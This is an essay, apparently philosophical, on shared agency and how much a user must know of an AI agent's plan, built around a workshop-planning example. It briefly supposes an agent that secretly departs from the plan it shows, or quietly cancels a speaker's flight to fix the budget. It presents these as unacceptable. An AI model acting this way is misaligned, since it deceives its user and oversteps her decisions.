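# How much of an AI agent's plan a person must know for their plans to mesh

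## What does it mean for two plans to mesh?

Shared agency is the branch of the philosophy of action that studies what people do together, such as painting a house, singing a duet or taking a trip. Partners rarely start from one finished plan. Each fills in a subplan for doing their own share. Two subplans mesh when the partners can carry out both in full. The term comes from the Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman, whose lecture *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022) condenses about three decades of work on the subject.

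People now divide work in a similar way with AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps for a user, using tools such as e-mail or a booking site. The user gives it the task and decides some of the steps. The agent decides others, sometimes dozens, and few users will follow every one. How much of the agent's part a user must know for the two parts to mesh depends first on what meshing means.

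### Planning alone

Bratman begins with one person, who plans to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan already affects him today, since he needs an airline ticket and no longer considers buying one to Paris instead. It also leaves much open, such as how he will get from the airport to her house. He doesn't need to decide that yet, as long as he can trust himself to decide in time. Most human plans are partial in this way, because people can work out only so many details in advance and often lack the information that would make the effort worthwhile.

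Bratman holds that rationality places several requirements on someone with a partial plan. They have to fill the plan in as time goes by, including the means to its end. Someone who intends to be in Boston but never buys a ticket is means-end incoherent. They also have to keep their different plans consistent, so that, given what they believe, all of them can succeed. Finally, their plans should be stable, so there is rational pressure against reopening a settled matter without new information.

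These requirements set intentions apart from wishes and predictions. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, points out that people want incompatible things all the time without being irrational, but that it is a mistake to intend two things one knows to be incompatible. A man who is awkward in company may believe that he will offend someone at the party without having to work out how to do it, but he would have to work it out if he intended to offend someone. The paper also names a requirement of agglomeration, which is that it should be possible to combine a person's intentions into one larger, consistent intention. Mesh is roughly this requirement applied to the intentions of two people.

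### Planning together

Two people can coordinate without doing anything together. Bratman takes the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's example of two friends walking down Fifth Avenue and adds a stranger who happens to walk beside them at about the same pace. All three avoid bumping into each other, and each can see what the others are doing, but only the friends are walking together, because they have a shared intention. On Bratman's account, a shared intention is a set of linked intentions, some in each friend, and doesn't require a group mind. It coordinates the friends' actions and further planning, and gives them a framework for bargaining when they disagree about the details.

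The 2022 lecture assembles such an intention from five building blocks, with a joint trip to Boston as the example.

1. Each partner intends that the two of them travel to Boston together. "Together" has a thin sense here, which two people who merely take the same plane would satisfy.
2. Each intends that the trip come about partly through the other's intention to make it. This excludes getting one's companion to Boston in the trunk of a car.
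3. Each intends that the trip proceed by way of subplans that mesh, and by way of mutual responsiveness, which is each partner's adjusting of plans and actions to the other's for the sake of the trip.
4. Each partner's intention persists, other things being equal, if and only if the other's does. Perhaps the trip would be no fun alone, or each needs the other's help in boarding the plane, or they have exchanged promises.
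5. All of this is to a large extent out in the open, in the sense that each partner could come to know it from evidence (how far into the details of the other's subplan this reaches is a separate matter).

That is a lot for two travellers to have in mind, but Bratman replies that most of it can stay implicit. They may consciously think only that they are doing this together, as long as each tends to keep track of the other's intentions and to be annoyed on noticing a failure to support them.

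The third block takes effect through the first two. A traveller who intends only her own journey has to keep only her own plans consistent. Once she intends the joint journey, by way of her companion's intention and of subplans that mesh, his part belongs to what she intends. The ordinary demand for consistency then counts against any choice that would make his part impossible, and the demand that she find means to what she intends gives her a reason to help him with the luggage. These requirements on individual plans therefore produce coordination between the two travellers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* reports that the philosopher Abraham Roth agrees that partners' plans constrain each other but doubts that the constraint comes from each one's individual intention to mesh.

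### Actual mesh and intended mesh

In the 2008 paper Bratman defines subplans as meshing when they are "co-realizable". Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science's *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, a set of university course notes, quotes his 2014 book, where subplans mesh when they can all succeed together. In his example of a joint trip to New York, one traveller plans that they will both drive and the other plans that they will both take the train. Either plan would get them there, but they cannot follow both on a single trip, so the subplans do not mesh and one or both must change.

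Under this definition, subplans can mesh without sharing any steps, as when one traveller books the seats and the other finds a hotel. The partners also don't need the same reasons for taking part. In the slides for a lecture, Bratman (2014) imagines two people who paint a house together, one because he can't stand the colour and the other because he can't stand the mildew.

In another way, mesh requires more. It is a property of the subplans taken together, so nobody can establish it by inspecting only one of them. It also depends on the world. If the railway cancels the evening train, two subplans that meshed before may no longer mesh, though neither traveller has changed anything. And since plans are partial, partners can lose mesh just by filling in the details. A plan to go to New York on Friday conflicts with very little, but specifying the 9.15 from a particular station, with a bicycle,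 adds many more possible conflicts.

This helps explain why Bratman's account of shared intention requires the partners to intend that their subplans mesh but doesn't require the subplans to mesh already. According to the 2014 slides, the subplans may not mesh yet, and the intention to make them mesh can frame the bargaining that gets them there. The driver and the train passenger can share an intention to go to New York while they are still arguing about the car. They would not share that intention if one of them planned to trick the other onto the train. The trickster would intend that they both arrive, and might even count on the other's wish to go, but would not intend to find compatible subplans.

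Plans can also mesh without anyone intending them to. The stranger on Fifth Avenue has a plan for getting down the street that is compatible with the friends' plan, but he is not walking with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the point with two house painters, one of whom plans to paint the whole house green and the other purple. Suppose they had both happened to pick green. Their subplans would mesh, and the house would get painted as long as nothing changed. But if neither was at all disposed to restore the agreement should it break down, the mesh would be a matter of luck, and the painters would lack the cooperative attitude that marks shared activity.

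### What an AI agent's plan is

An AI agent's plan is a partial plan, a list of steps that the agent fills in and revises as it works. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs something from the user. If a user gives it the receipts from a business trip, it might list the steps (transcribe each photo, pull out the amount and the vendor, categorise the expense, submit it), find that a hotel charge exceeds the nightly cap, ask whether it may fetch the company's expense policy, and carry on with an amended list. Whether the agent *intends* any of this is a hard question, but we can ask about mesh without answering it. Mesh is a relation between courses of action, and a list of steps can clash with someone's plans whatever goes on inside the system that produced it.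 Intended mesh does seem to require a mind, but Bratman no longer claims that his conditions for shared intention are necessary as well as sufficient. He did in 1992, but according to *Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science*, he gave this up in 1997 and allowed that shared intention might be "multiply realizable". Other mechanisms may therefore do the job that his building blocks specify. For an agent, we need to find out whether it adjusts its steps when the user's plans require it. The theory allows for this but doesn't guarantee that any particular agent does it.

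Bratman restricts his account to small groups in which nobody has authority over anybody else, such as a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. It therefore doesn't cover the authority users have over their agents. I don't think this damages the definition of mesh, because the players in an orchestra also need parts they can play at the same time. But it does make the bargaining lopsided, and a user may be able to stop the agent's next step, which neither singer in a duet can do to the other.

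### The workshop

Suppose that Ana is organising a workshop with the help of an agent, on a budget of €10,000. The agent's subplan has twelve steps:

1. search for venues;
2. compare their prices;
3. check when they are available;
4. reserve a room, which fixes the dates;
5. pay a non-refundable deposit of €2,000;
6. search for caterers;
7. choose a menu;
8. order the catering for €3,000;
9. search Ana's e-mail for the addresses of past attendees;
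10. design an invitation card with no date on it;
11. send dated invitations to 60 people;
12. file the receipts.

Ana's own subplan is shorter. She chooses the speakers, books their travel for €6,000 and publishes a programme with dates.

If nothing else costs money, the agent spends €5,000 and Ana spends €6,000, for a total of €11,000, which is €1,000 over budget. The subplans fail to mesh, though neither is faulty alone, since each would leave thousands of euros unspent. Only all three payments together exceed the budget. The deposit and the catering come to €5,000, the deposit and the travel to €8,000, and the catering and the travel to €9,000. Ana and the agent may still both be working towards mesh, in which case they have to settle how to cover the extra €1,000, with a cheaper menu or one fewer speaker.

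The example resembles a real case. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how four AI agents set out in 2025 to hold an event for 100 people in the San Francisco area. One of them made up a budget, and the group used it to look for venues until one turned out to cost $7,500. They ended up in a public park, where 23 people came. Their problem was a false belief about the money, but Ana and her agent can overspend even if both know the budget exactly. Agents have also gained access to real funds. Konsel-Taylor (2026), in *AI can plan your dream event*, a Newsweek opinion piece, warns that they can now book a venue and move money in seconds.

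### Knowledge, access and veto

Ana has *knowledge* of a step in the agent's plan, such as paying the €2,000 deposit, if she is aware that the agent will take it or has taken it. She has *access* to the step if she could find out about it, whether or not she ever does. She has a *veto* over the step if she can stop it before it takes effect.

Existing products can supply access, knowledge and a veto separately. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes a to-do checklist in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which shows the agent's planned actions as it works and lets users question or change them at any time. A similar list would give Ana access to information about the deposit, but she still wouldn't know about it if she spent the afternoon on the phone with speakers and never looked at the list. If she learned of the deposit from her bank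 the next morning, she would be too late to veto it because the money would already be gone.

Ana can also have a veto over a step she knows nothing about. In Anthropic's Claude apps, users can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". If Ana blocked payments, she would stop the deposit without ever having heard of it. Under "needs approval", the agent sends an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse a step before the agent takes it. Someone might let the agent read a calendar freely but require a prompt before it sends an invitation. A prompt gives the user both knowledge of the step and a veto over it if they read it, but Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune prompts out when a task involves dozens of actions. Claude Code therefore also has a Plan Mode, in which the user reviews, edits and approves the whole plan before anything happens,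 and can still step in while the agent carries it out. Ana could then strike out the deposit on the first morning, or approve it along with the other eleven steps and turn to her speakers.

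## Does meshing require knowing the other's plan?

The definition of mesh does not require either party to know the other's plan. Whether Ana and her agent can both carry out their subplans in full depends on dates, prices and bookings. If the budget were €12,000 instead of €10,000, they could both do so even if Ana had never heard of the deposit and the agent had no record of the speakers' travel.

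Two people's plans can mesh even if neither knows that the other exists. Butterfill (2016), in *Planning for Collective Agency*, imagines two strangers who each decide to paint the same large bridge red. They start at opposite ends and don't learn of each other until they meet in the middle. Each intends that her painting should turn the bridge red wholly or in part, so both can succeed. If each had planned to paint every metre herself, they could not both have succeeded.

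The strangers' subplans mesh, but the two are not painting the bridge together. That leaves open whether people must know each other's subplans to act together, and whether they must know them to keep the subplans meshing when something changes. Philosophers of shared agency have argued mostly about the first question.

### Bratman's knowledge condition

In 2008 Bratman listed seven conditions for acting together, the last of which is common knowledge of the other six. In his sense, two people have common knowledge of something if each knows it and both the fact and their knowledge of it are out in the open between them, so that each is at least in a position to know that the other knows, and so on. He includes this condition because people who share an intention go on to plan together how to carry it out, which they could hardly do without knowing that they share it.

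The other six conditions concern what the partners intend and how their intentions and actions connect. For instance, each partner intends the joint trip and intends that their subplans mesh. From common knowledge of these conditions, a traveller knows that her companion intends their subplans to mesh, but not what his subplan is, such as which hotel he has in mind. He may not have chosen a hotel yet, since plans are partial. If the common knowledge had to include finished subplans, the condition would exclude everyone who agrees to go to New York before working out how.

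In the 2022 lecture, Bratman weakens the condition, asking only that his building blocks be "epistemically accessible" to each partner. A traveller could meet this condition without having found anything out. The building blocks are still the partners' intentions and the links between them. Subplans are included only in that each partner intends them to mesh, and neither text extends the condition to their contents.

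Mutual responsiveness does seem to require some knowledge of the content of the other's plan. Bratman's example in the lecture is a cellist who syncs her part with the viola's, which she can't do without hearing the viola. But she only needs to hear what the violist is playing now, and doesn't need to know his fingering or how he means to phrase the last movement. To be responsive, people need information about whatever requires an adjustment, in time to make it, and that can be much less than the other's whole subplan.

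### The hired painters

Bratman leaves the content of subplans out of his knowledge condition. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro goes further and denies that partners have to know it. In *Massively Shared Agency* (2011), Shapiro wants a theory that covers firms and armies as well as duets, and he builds it on a small case. Abel wants his house painted, so he offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as they are told. He tells Baker to scrape off the old paint and Charlie to put on the new. Baker scrapes the front of the house, and Charlie paints it while Baker scrapes the back.

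Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting. Baker replies that it makes no difference to him, because he will get his money anyway. Shapiro infers that Baker never intended that the two of them paint the house, since someone with that intention would have picked up the brush himself, argued with Charlie or at least told Abel. Yet if Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, it seems that they will have painted the house together. According to Shapiro, they share a plan. Someone designed it at least partly for them, so that they could do the job by following it, and each of them accepts it.

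On this view, accepting a plan means committing to do one's own part and to let the others do theirs. The second commitment does not require knowing what the others will do. Baker can commit to letting Charlie do his part without knowing which colour Charlie will use or which window frames he will leave out. Shapiro also allows a person to accept his own part without knowing what it is. Someone who turns up on Monday knowing only that he will do whatever the plan assigns him has accepted his part.

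Shapiro thinks, however, that a shared plan must be at least "publicly accessible", meaning that the participants could, if they wished, discover the parts of it that concern them and the people they are likely to deal with. The plan is accessible even if nobody ever looks. He doesn't require access to the whole plan. In his later example of a telephone company, a bookkeeper in Omaha and a line installer in Los Angeles never deal with each other, so neither would have to be able to look up the other's tasks.

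Shapiro rejects requiring common knowledge of the plan's content as too onerous, because the larger the group, the less likely it is that most members could know the entire plan. Ana has only one partner, but the burden also depends on how much plan each partner produces, and one agent can produce a great deal. Ana could quickly learn twelve steps, but not twelve hundred. The argument therefore also applies to a person with a busy agent, though even if nobody can know the entire plan, people may still need to know some of it.

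Shapiro also moves rather quickly from blind acceptance to public accessibility. If Baker accepts Charlie's part whatever it is, why must he be able to find out what it is? The best answer is probably another of Shapiro's conditions, that participants settle their conflicts peacefully and openly. Shapiro notes that one painter may accept that the other will paint, but not that the other may have the ladder for the next hour. They have no shared plan for the ladder yet, and they may quarrel over it later. They can't settle that quarrel openly if one of them can't find out when the other wants the ladder.

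### Acting together without knowing it

Shapiro's weaker condition still requires common knowledge that there is a shared plan, that people are intentionally following their parts and that they settle their conflicts openly. Blomberg (2016), in *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency*, doubts that even this kind of condition belongs in theories such as Bratman's, which build joint action out of individuals' intentions and beliefs. He observes that most such theories include a common-knowledge condition, which has typically been taken for granted. He argues that people can be jointly responsible for what they do, and can treat each other as partners rather than tools, without common knowledge of the intentions and beliefs behind their actions. He finds one argument for the condition intuitively compelling, but it rests on premises that these theories cannot use.

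The disagreement with Bratman is smaller than it looks, because his conditions are meant to be jointly sufficient, and a sufficient set can include a condition that isn't necessary. In *Three strategies for shared intention*, Butterfill (2025) lists common knowledge among the points on which theories of this family still conflict. He also says that nobody has published a successful counterexample to Bratman's theory in three decades. That claim and Blomberg's argument could both be correct. If partners don't have to know each other's intentions, it would be odd to require them to know details such as each other's travel arrangements.

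The philosopher Jules Salomone-Sehr removes still more. According to Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, people act together if and only if their activities conform to a common plan and that plan helps to explain why they conform to it jointly. A plan here is a description of a sequence of actions, which one can write as

P = ⟨A, G, h⟩

where A is a set of actions, G is a set of purposes, and h is a function that represents how the actions depend on one another. For the workshop, A would include reserving the room and sending the invitations, G would include holding the event within budget, and h would record that the invitations depend on the reservation, because the reservation fixes the date. Neither the triple nor the two conditions mention what anybody knows.

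Salomone-Sehr tests the idea on a dancer so vain that she does her best only when alone on stage. Her choreographer wants both her best and a full company, so he lies to her and arranges the stage so that she never notices the others. She takes part in a tableau while believing she is dancing a solo. In a more everyday case, commuters in a subway station step on footprint stickers without thinking and so carry out a plan to prevent congestion. Salomone-Sehr counts both as shared activity but concedes that cases like the dancer's are marginal.

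In both examples, though, somebody knew how the parts fitted together. The choreographer placed the dancers, and a planner worked out where the stickers should go. Salomone-Sehr also describes a mechanism with no planner, in which something like Darwinian selection preserves patterns of activity. That may explain how some customs arise, but selection takes many repetitions, and Ana is holding only one workshop, so someone has to fit its parts together.

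### Planning everyone's part

The views so far give each partner a separate plan and differ over how much each must know about the other's. Butterfill's 2016 chapter describes an alternative in which each partner plans the whole task. Suppose two people have to get a table out through a narrow doorway. Where each should grip it and when each should lift depend on what the other does. Under *interconnected planning*, which Butterfill attributes to Bratman, each forms a view of the other's plan and fits her own to it. Under *parallel planning*, each asks how two people in their position should move the table and makes a single plan that covers both people's actions, so neither has to think about the other's plan.

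Planning the parts together can help when many constraints link them. Butterfill asks the reader to imagine organising a workshop and a wedding with some of the same guests. A single plan for both events lets the organiser treat transport as one problem instead of solving it twice. Ana might benefit in the same way from planning the speakers, the room and the catering together, including the steps she leaves to the agent.

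Parallel planning works only if the partners' plans match, which Butterfill defines as having no discrepancy that matters for either partner. Ana's plan for the workshop covers both her own part and what she expects the agent to do. If the agent actually plans something else, the discrepancy matters for her when correcting it would require her own part to be significantly different. If she expects sandwiches for €3,000 and the agent has chosen soup at the same price, she can leave her speakers and programme as they are. If she expects catering to cost €1,000, she will think that everything fits within €9,000, but the true figure of €3,000 will require her to reconsider the travel bookings. So even the model in which each partner plans everything allows errors about the other's part, as long as correcting them would change nothing important in one's own.

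Butterfill himself raises an obvious objection. If the elements of a plan are intentions, someone who plans her partner's actions seems to intend things that she knows only her partner will do, which looks either irrational or confused. He responds by appealing to motor representations, the states that guide movements such as reaching and grasping, rather than to a special attitude, akin to intention, towards other people's actions. Motor representations occur both when a person performs an action and when she watches someone else perform it. Some experiments suggest that people acting together have a single representation of the whole action. That would make parallel planning possible without confusion, although Butterfill presents it as a conjecture.

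The defence fits the table example better than the workshop example. Butterfill distinguishes motor processes from the kind of planning people get their diaries out for, which is the kind Ana is doing. She can still put herself in the agent's place and think through what it should do, much as one can tell a friend how to get round an obstacle, but this produces a forecast or a set of instructions. She also cannot count on the agent to arrive at the same plan. In another of Butterfill's examples, two parents are changing a baby's nappy. One is holding the baby and the other is standing next to the clean nappies, so there is one obvious way to divide the work. There is no similarly obvious choice of caterer or time to pay a deposit. Butterfill accepts that similar planning abilities, the surroundings and some experimenting will not always be enough to make plans match, and that interconnected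 planning, which requires somebody to look at the other's plan, may then be useful.

### Ignorance and deception

If partners don't need to know each other's subplans, it can seem hard to say what is wrong with deliberately keeping them ignorant. In Bratman's example, the driver doesn't know that his companion means to trick him onto the train. A traveller who never asked which hotel his friend had booked doesn't know his friend's subplan either.

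In Shapiro's version, a cook plans to deglaze a pan with water, which loosens the browned bits. Her partner would rather use wine. While she isn't looking, he replaces the water in her measuring cup with wine, and she pours it into the pan without noticing. The dinner gets made, partly through her own intentional actions, but not in the way she planned. Her partner relied on her intention to cook with him but defeated her subplan for doing it. Shapiro uses the case to explain why Bratman needs an intention that subplans mesh.

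Suppose she had planned only to deglaze the pan with whatever was in the cup. She would know no more about her partner's subplan, but both subplans would succeed. In the original story, the swap makes her subplan fail because it specified the liquid. Plans can mesh even when one person doesn't know another's step, provided that person's own subplan leaves the matter open. The same test applies to the vain dancer. Her movements all fit those of the others, but if she planned to dance alone, her plan has failed. Salomone-Sehr can still count her as acting with the company, because the account requires only a common plan that explains the dancers' conformity to it. She doesn't meet Bratman's conditions, since she doesn't intend to dance with anyone.

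Access doesn't neatly separate ignorance from deception. The cook could have sniffed the cup, but she had no reason to, because as far as she knew it still contained water. A person with access to a plan will often check it only when something prompts them to, so a deceiver can succeed by making sure nothing does.

Not all deception destroys a shared intention. In the 2022 lecture, Bratman asks whether sharing an intention always puts people under obligations to each other, and one of his hard cases is a person who takes part because the other has seriously deceived them. The question presupposes that the two can still share an intention. A man might persuade a friend to come to Boston by lying about the weather, then make every arrangement with her openly. He has deceived her about her reasons for going, but he hasn't tried to bypass her subplan.

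Full knowledge does not guarantee partnership either. Butterfill's 2016 chapter describes two women handcuffed to the steering wheel of a moving car. Each wants the other dead and is willing to die as well. Each intends to drive off a cliff, sees that the other intends this too, and comes to rely on the other's intention because her own gun has fallen out of reach. They know all of this about each other, and their subplans mesh perfectly. Butterfill doubts that they are acting together in the way friends do, because each treats the other's intention merely as an opportunity to exploit.

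So a long list of things Ana hasn't read is not in itself a sign of trouble. If the agent picks a caterer without mentioning it and she has no view about caterers, she just doesn't know about that part of the plan. If she has asked for a vegetarian menu and the agent orders a cheaper one with meat while its list still shows the vegetarian one, she is in the same position as the cook with the measuring cup. How often agents depart from the plans they show is an empirical question.

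### Who has to notice a conflict?

The strangers' plans for the bridge mesh only by luck, like those of the two house painters who both happened to pick green. Salomone-Sehr gives a starker case. Two people who have had no contact each plan that both of them will jump at the same moment, and both then jump. If one had decided to wait a second, the other would have jumped anyway.

Plans that mesh by prior arrangement can be fragile, as can plans that mesh by luck. Shapiro discusses what Bratman calls prepackaged cooperation, in which people settle everything in advance and then follow the plan without attending to each other. Two singers might perform a duet by watching the clock, each coming in at the agreed second. Their parts mesh by design, and each singer may know the other's part by heart. But if the soprano loses her place, the tenor will keep singing by the clock. Knowing the plan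 doesn't help him, because he isn't aware that she has departed from it.

To restore mesh after a change, someone has to notice that the subplans now conflict, someone has to alter a subplan, and anyone whose own steps are affected has to hear of it. Noticing the conflict seems to require only one partner who can see the relevant parts of both subplans, although Bratman asks for responsiveness "of each to each", which suggests that both should be watching. Suppose Ana moves the workshop from Thursday to Friday because of a speaker. If the agent can see her calendar, it can compare the new date with its catering order and move the order. Ana doesn't have to know when the caterers were due. Alternatively, Ana could notice the conflict by reading the agent's list, and the agent wouldn't have to know anything about her speakers.

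Someone outside the shared work can also be the one who notices a conflict. Abel keeps Baker and Charlie out of each other's way, first by giving them separate tasks and then by settling any clash. Sometimes a simple obstacle is enough. If Ana and the agent pay with the same card, which has a €10,000 limit, the bank will refuse the payment that would exceed it, and whoever is paying will learn that something is wrong without having seen the other's plan. This is a poor substitute for a partner who pays attention, because they discover the conflict only after most of the money has gone.

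A partnership may still be a partnership when only one side pays attention. Bratman allows that other mechanisms may serve the same function as his building blocks. Shapiro drops the requirement of mutual responsiveness in intention, because people who follow a plan made by someone else may be highly unresponsive to each other's intentions. He admits that we can then no longer say that everyone in a shared activity works together, and he suggests that some of them merely "participate". A user who leaves it to an agent to pay all the attention may also merely participate, even though the task was originally hers.

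### When the agent does the noticing

If the agent is the one that notices clashes, how much Ana knows of its twelve steps matters less than how much it can find out about her speakers, bookings and programme. If she arranges a speaker's travel by telephone and writes nothing down, the agent can't compare the flight with the workshop dates. Users who want to be spared the details of an agent's plan may therefore have to share more of their own plans with it.

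Some conflicts also don't show up in a calendar or a budget. Water and wine both work well for deglazing a pan, so using one causes a conflict only if the cook wanted the other. To notice such a conflict, an agent would need to know which of its choices Ana has left open and which she has already settled, perhaps without saying so. Ana is the better judge of that, but she can judge only the choices she hears about.

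In the kitchen case, only the partner who swapped the liquids had noticed the conflict, and he removed it by making sure that the cook's subplan failed and his own succeeded. One partner's noticing is therefore enough only if that partner is also disposed to resolve the conflict acceptably, either by changing its own steps where the other has left it free to do so or by telling the other about the conflict. An agent that discovers the €1,000 overspend could choose a cheaper menu, if Ana has left the menu to it, or it could tell her. Quietly cancelling a speaker's flight would also balance the budget, but it would not be an acceptable way to resolve the conflict.

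If the agent reports no conflicts, Ana can't tell whether there are none or it has missed some. When both partners watch for conflicts, each may catch what the other overlooks. When only one does, an oversight goes uncorrected until it causes a problem, such as 60 guests arriving on a day with no lunch. The argument for letting one partner watch for conflicts therefore shows that plans can mesh without the other partner's knowledge, but not that the other partner is entitled to rely on their meshing. To rely on it, Ana needs some evidence of how well this agent notices conflicts in tasks like hers, or enough access to its plan to check the parts where a mistake would be serious.

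### Authority without knowledge

Since Bratman's account leaves out relations of authority, one could object that his conclusions about who needs to know what don't apply to Ana, who gives the agent its orders.

Shapiro supplies part of the missing theory. In his central example, some friends sail from New York to Nova Scotia and, after a badly coordinated first trip, appoint one of the group captain. On his definition, she has authority over the others if she intends them to adopt her orders as subplans and revise their other subplans to fit, they intend to do so, and all of this is common knowledge. Authority is thus another way to make plans mesh, alongside discussion and bargaining. It is often faster, since an order can immediately settle a question that the friends might otherwise argue about throughout a storm.

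The captain still has to find out some of what the crew intend. Shapiro points out that if she wants to rig the sail herself, she must learn whether anyone else intends to rig it. If she decides to dock in Maine, she must make sure the crew aren't planning to dock in Nova Scotia. The crew can know less because she is attending to how their parts fit. Likewise, Baker can accept Charlie's part without knowing what it is because Abel, who designed both parts, knows what they are and will step in if they clash.

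Ana has Abel's authority, but she may know as little about the agent's steps as Baker knows about Charlie's. The agent often knows more about the plan than she does, but it has no authority to settle a conflict against her wishes. Shapiro's case for submitting to an authority relies partly on the person in charge being trustworthy and knowing more about what to do, or on deference saving effort at little risk of error. When one partner has the knowledge and the other has the authority, the fact that Baker need not know doesn't show that Ana need not know. Ana has to either learn what the agent knows before she decides or leave the decision to the agent.

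Another version of the painters' story is closer to her situation. Abel hires the two men but doesn't tell them how to do the job. Baker picks up a scraper and Charlie says that in that case he'll paint, which pleases Baker because he can't stand the fumes. The workers have designed the plan themselves, and Abel may not know who does what, though he is still paying for the work. People often delegate like this, which suggests that someone can have authority over a plan without knowing its details. But Shapiro requires participants who are the main designers of an activity to intend the whole of it, because otherwise nothing would motivate them to finish planning it. Baker can be indifferent to whether Charlie quits only if someone else looks after the plan.

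The same presumably holds for an agent that fills in most of a plan. If it treats its twelve steps as Baker treats his scraping, it will order lunch even if all the speakers have cancelled. It has to adjust its steps so that the workshop as a whole succeeds, whether or not we call that an intention. It also has to speak up when Ana gives an order without knowing a relevant fact. She is free to move the workshop to another week, but if she doesn't know that the agent has already paid for the room, she may lose €2,000, and only the agent is in a position to warn her.

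## Which parts of a partner's plan does coordination depend on?

Ana needs to know about the deposit before she moves the workshop, but she hardly needs to know how the agent compared venue prices. The philosophers' accounts are vague about the boundary between steps she needs to know about and steps she doesn't. Some computer scientists have tried to draw it exactly, because anyone who builds a collaborating program must decide what it should track and what it should report.

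### Kate and Dan's dinner

In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) present SharedPlans, a theory intended as a specification for computer systems that work with people or with each other. Its central term is the recipe, which is a set of steps that amount to doing an action when carried out under certain constraints. A recipe for dinner might be to make an appetizer, a main course and a dessert in a clean kitchen. Most of these steps have recipes of their own, so the complete recipe is a tree that ends in basic actions, which a person can carry out directly.

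A group has a collaborative plan when it has three components:

1. The members mutually believe in a recipe, which may be partial. Each believes that it is a way to do the action, believes that the others believe this, and so on.
2. Each member intends that the group do the action, and that the other members succeed in their parts.
3. Individual members or subgroups have plans for the parts.

The second component relies on a distinction between intending *to* do something and intending *that* something be the case. Kate can intend to make an appetizer, but for Dan's lasagna she can only intend that he be able to make it. With that intention, she won't knowingly get in his way and is inclined to help him when helping takes little effort, but she isn't committed to working out how to make lasagna.

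In the paper's main example, Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes the lasagna and they make the dessert together. Neither needs to know the details of the other's dish. But they can't both use the same pan at once, so each has to consider possible conflicts when choosing how to cook, and tell the other about any they find. Because they share the dessert, they both have to know how they will make it, down to the steps that one of them does alone. If it is a cake, Kate has to know that Dan will whip the egg whites and chop the nuts, but not how he will do it.

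A SharedPlan is full when the recipe is complete and members have taken on every basic action in it. Groups rarely have a full SharedPlan before they have done some of the work, and even then no member may know the whole recipe tree. A partial SharedPlan can lack some of the recipe, leave steps unassigned, or include members' unfinished plans for their own steps. Members can have a partial SharedPlan even before they start on a recipe, provided they have a complete plan for finding one. Ana and the agent could therefore share a plan before either knew who would do the catering, as long as they had agreed on how to decide.

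### Which recipe will Kate use?

Suppose that the group assigns a complex step, such as making the appetizer, to Kate alone. For a full SharedPlan, Grosz and Kraus require four things:

1. Kate intends to make the appetizer, and the group mutually believes that she does.
2. There is a particular recipe for which Kate has a full plan.
3. The group mutually believes that there is some recipe with which Kate can make the appetizer, and for which she has a full plan.
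4. The group mutually believes that all the other members intend that Kate be able to make the appetizer.

The difference between the second and third requirements answers the question of what Dan must know. In slightly simplified notation, with R for a recipe and MB for mutual belief, they are

Kate: ∃R FullPlan(Kate, appetizer, R)

Group: MB( ∃R [ CanDo(Kate, appetizer, R) ∧ FullPlan(Kate, appetizer, R) ] )

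The symbol ∃R means "there is a recipe R". In the second line it is inside the belief, so the group believes that a suitable recipe exists but doesn't have to believe of any particular recipe that it is Kate's. Similarly, someone can know that one of the neighbours has a spare key without knowing which. Under this definition, Dan therefore doesn't have to know Kate's recipe or even be able to find it out, whereas Shapiro requires that plans be accessible.

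Dan needs to believe both that Kate can make the appetizer and that she has a recipe she believes she can follow. These beliefs are separate, because he might think she is able but expect her to doubt it, or think she is confident about a recipe that won't work. Grosz and Kraus add that members have to communicate enough about their plans to convince the others that they can do their parts. If Ana relies on the agent to find a room, she doesn't need to know its method, but she needs some reason to think it has one that will work.

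The fourth requirement is that Kate intend Dan to be able to do the part he has actually taken on. If she intended only that the two of them make dinner, she could take the lasagna pan for her own dish, since Dan could make spaghetti and dinner would still happen. Similarly, an agent that cared only about holding some workshop might book a cheaper room in another week and leave Ana to find other speakers.

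### The mushrooms

Kate decides to make mushroom puffs with all the mushrooms in the kitchen. Dan's lasagna recipe also calls for mushrooms, but Kate doesn't know that. Under Grosz and Kraus's theory, a person may not hold intentions that she believes conflict. Kate has no such belief, so she can satisfy every requirement of the theory and still leave Dan without mushrooms.

The paper's theory ensures that partners don't knowingly adopt conflicting subplans, but Kate's and Dan's subplans conflict without anyone knowing it. The paper's claim that its definitions ensure that subplans mesh is therefore too strong, given the definition of mesh used so far.

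Grosz and Kraus consider two ways to catch every conflict. Partners could work out every way the others might do their parts and every resource each way would use. Besides the computation this takes, avoiding every possible conflict would leave them with very few options. Or they could continuously tell each other everything about their plans, which would take an enormous amount of communication. Since neither is practical, the theory sets only a minimum for what partners must know, and designers can add more. Grosz and Kraus suggest that the recipes for some kinds of work might name the resources that partners could end up competing for, and they expect designers to have partners share more information where an undetected conflict would do serious harm.

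### Hiring someone instead

Kate might pay a mechanic to change the oil in her car. Grosz and Kraus call this contracting out and distinguish it from collaboration. Kate must believe that some action of hers, such as paying, will get the mechanic to do the job, and she must intend to take that action. She must also intend that the mechanic be able to do the job. She therefore can't plan to drive the car to a meeting on Monday afternoon if she expects the mechanic to be working on it then, so even after hiring someone she needs to know when the car will be unavailable.

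A contractor doesn't have to intend that the whole job succeed. This is true of Baker, who does the scraping, and of Tony in another example, who makes the noodles for the lasagna in exchange for an evening of child care from Dan. An agent could work for Ana on the same terms, but she would then have to notice every conflict herself. Under the theory, she can know so little about the agent's recipes partly because the theory assumes the agent is a collaborator, who also intends that she succeed.

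### Public and private steps

Brafman and Domshlak (2008), in *From One to Many*, give a way to identify the steps that can cause conflicts. They wanted to make it easier for a computer to plan for several cooperating machines, and to show formally that this is easier when the machines interact little.

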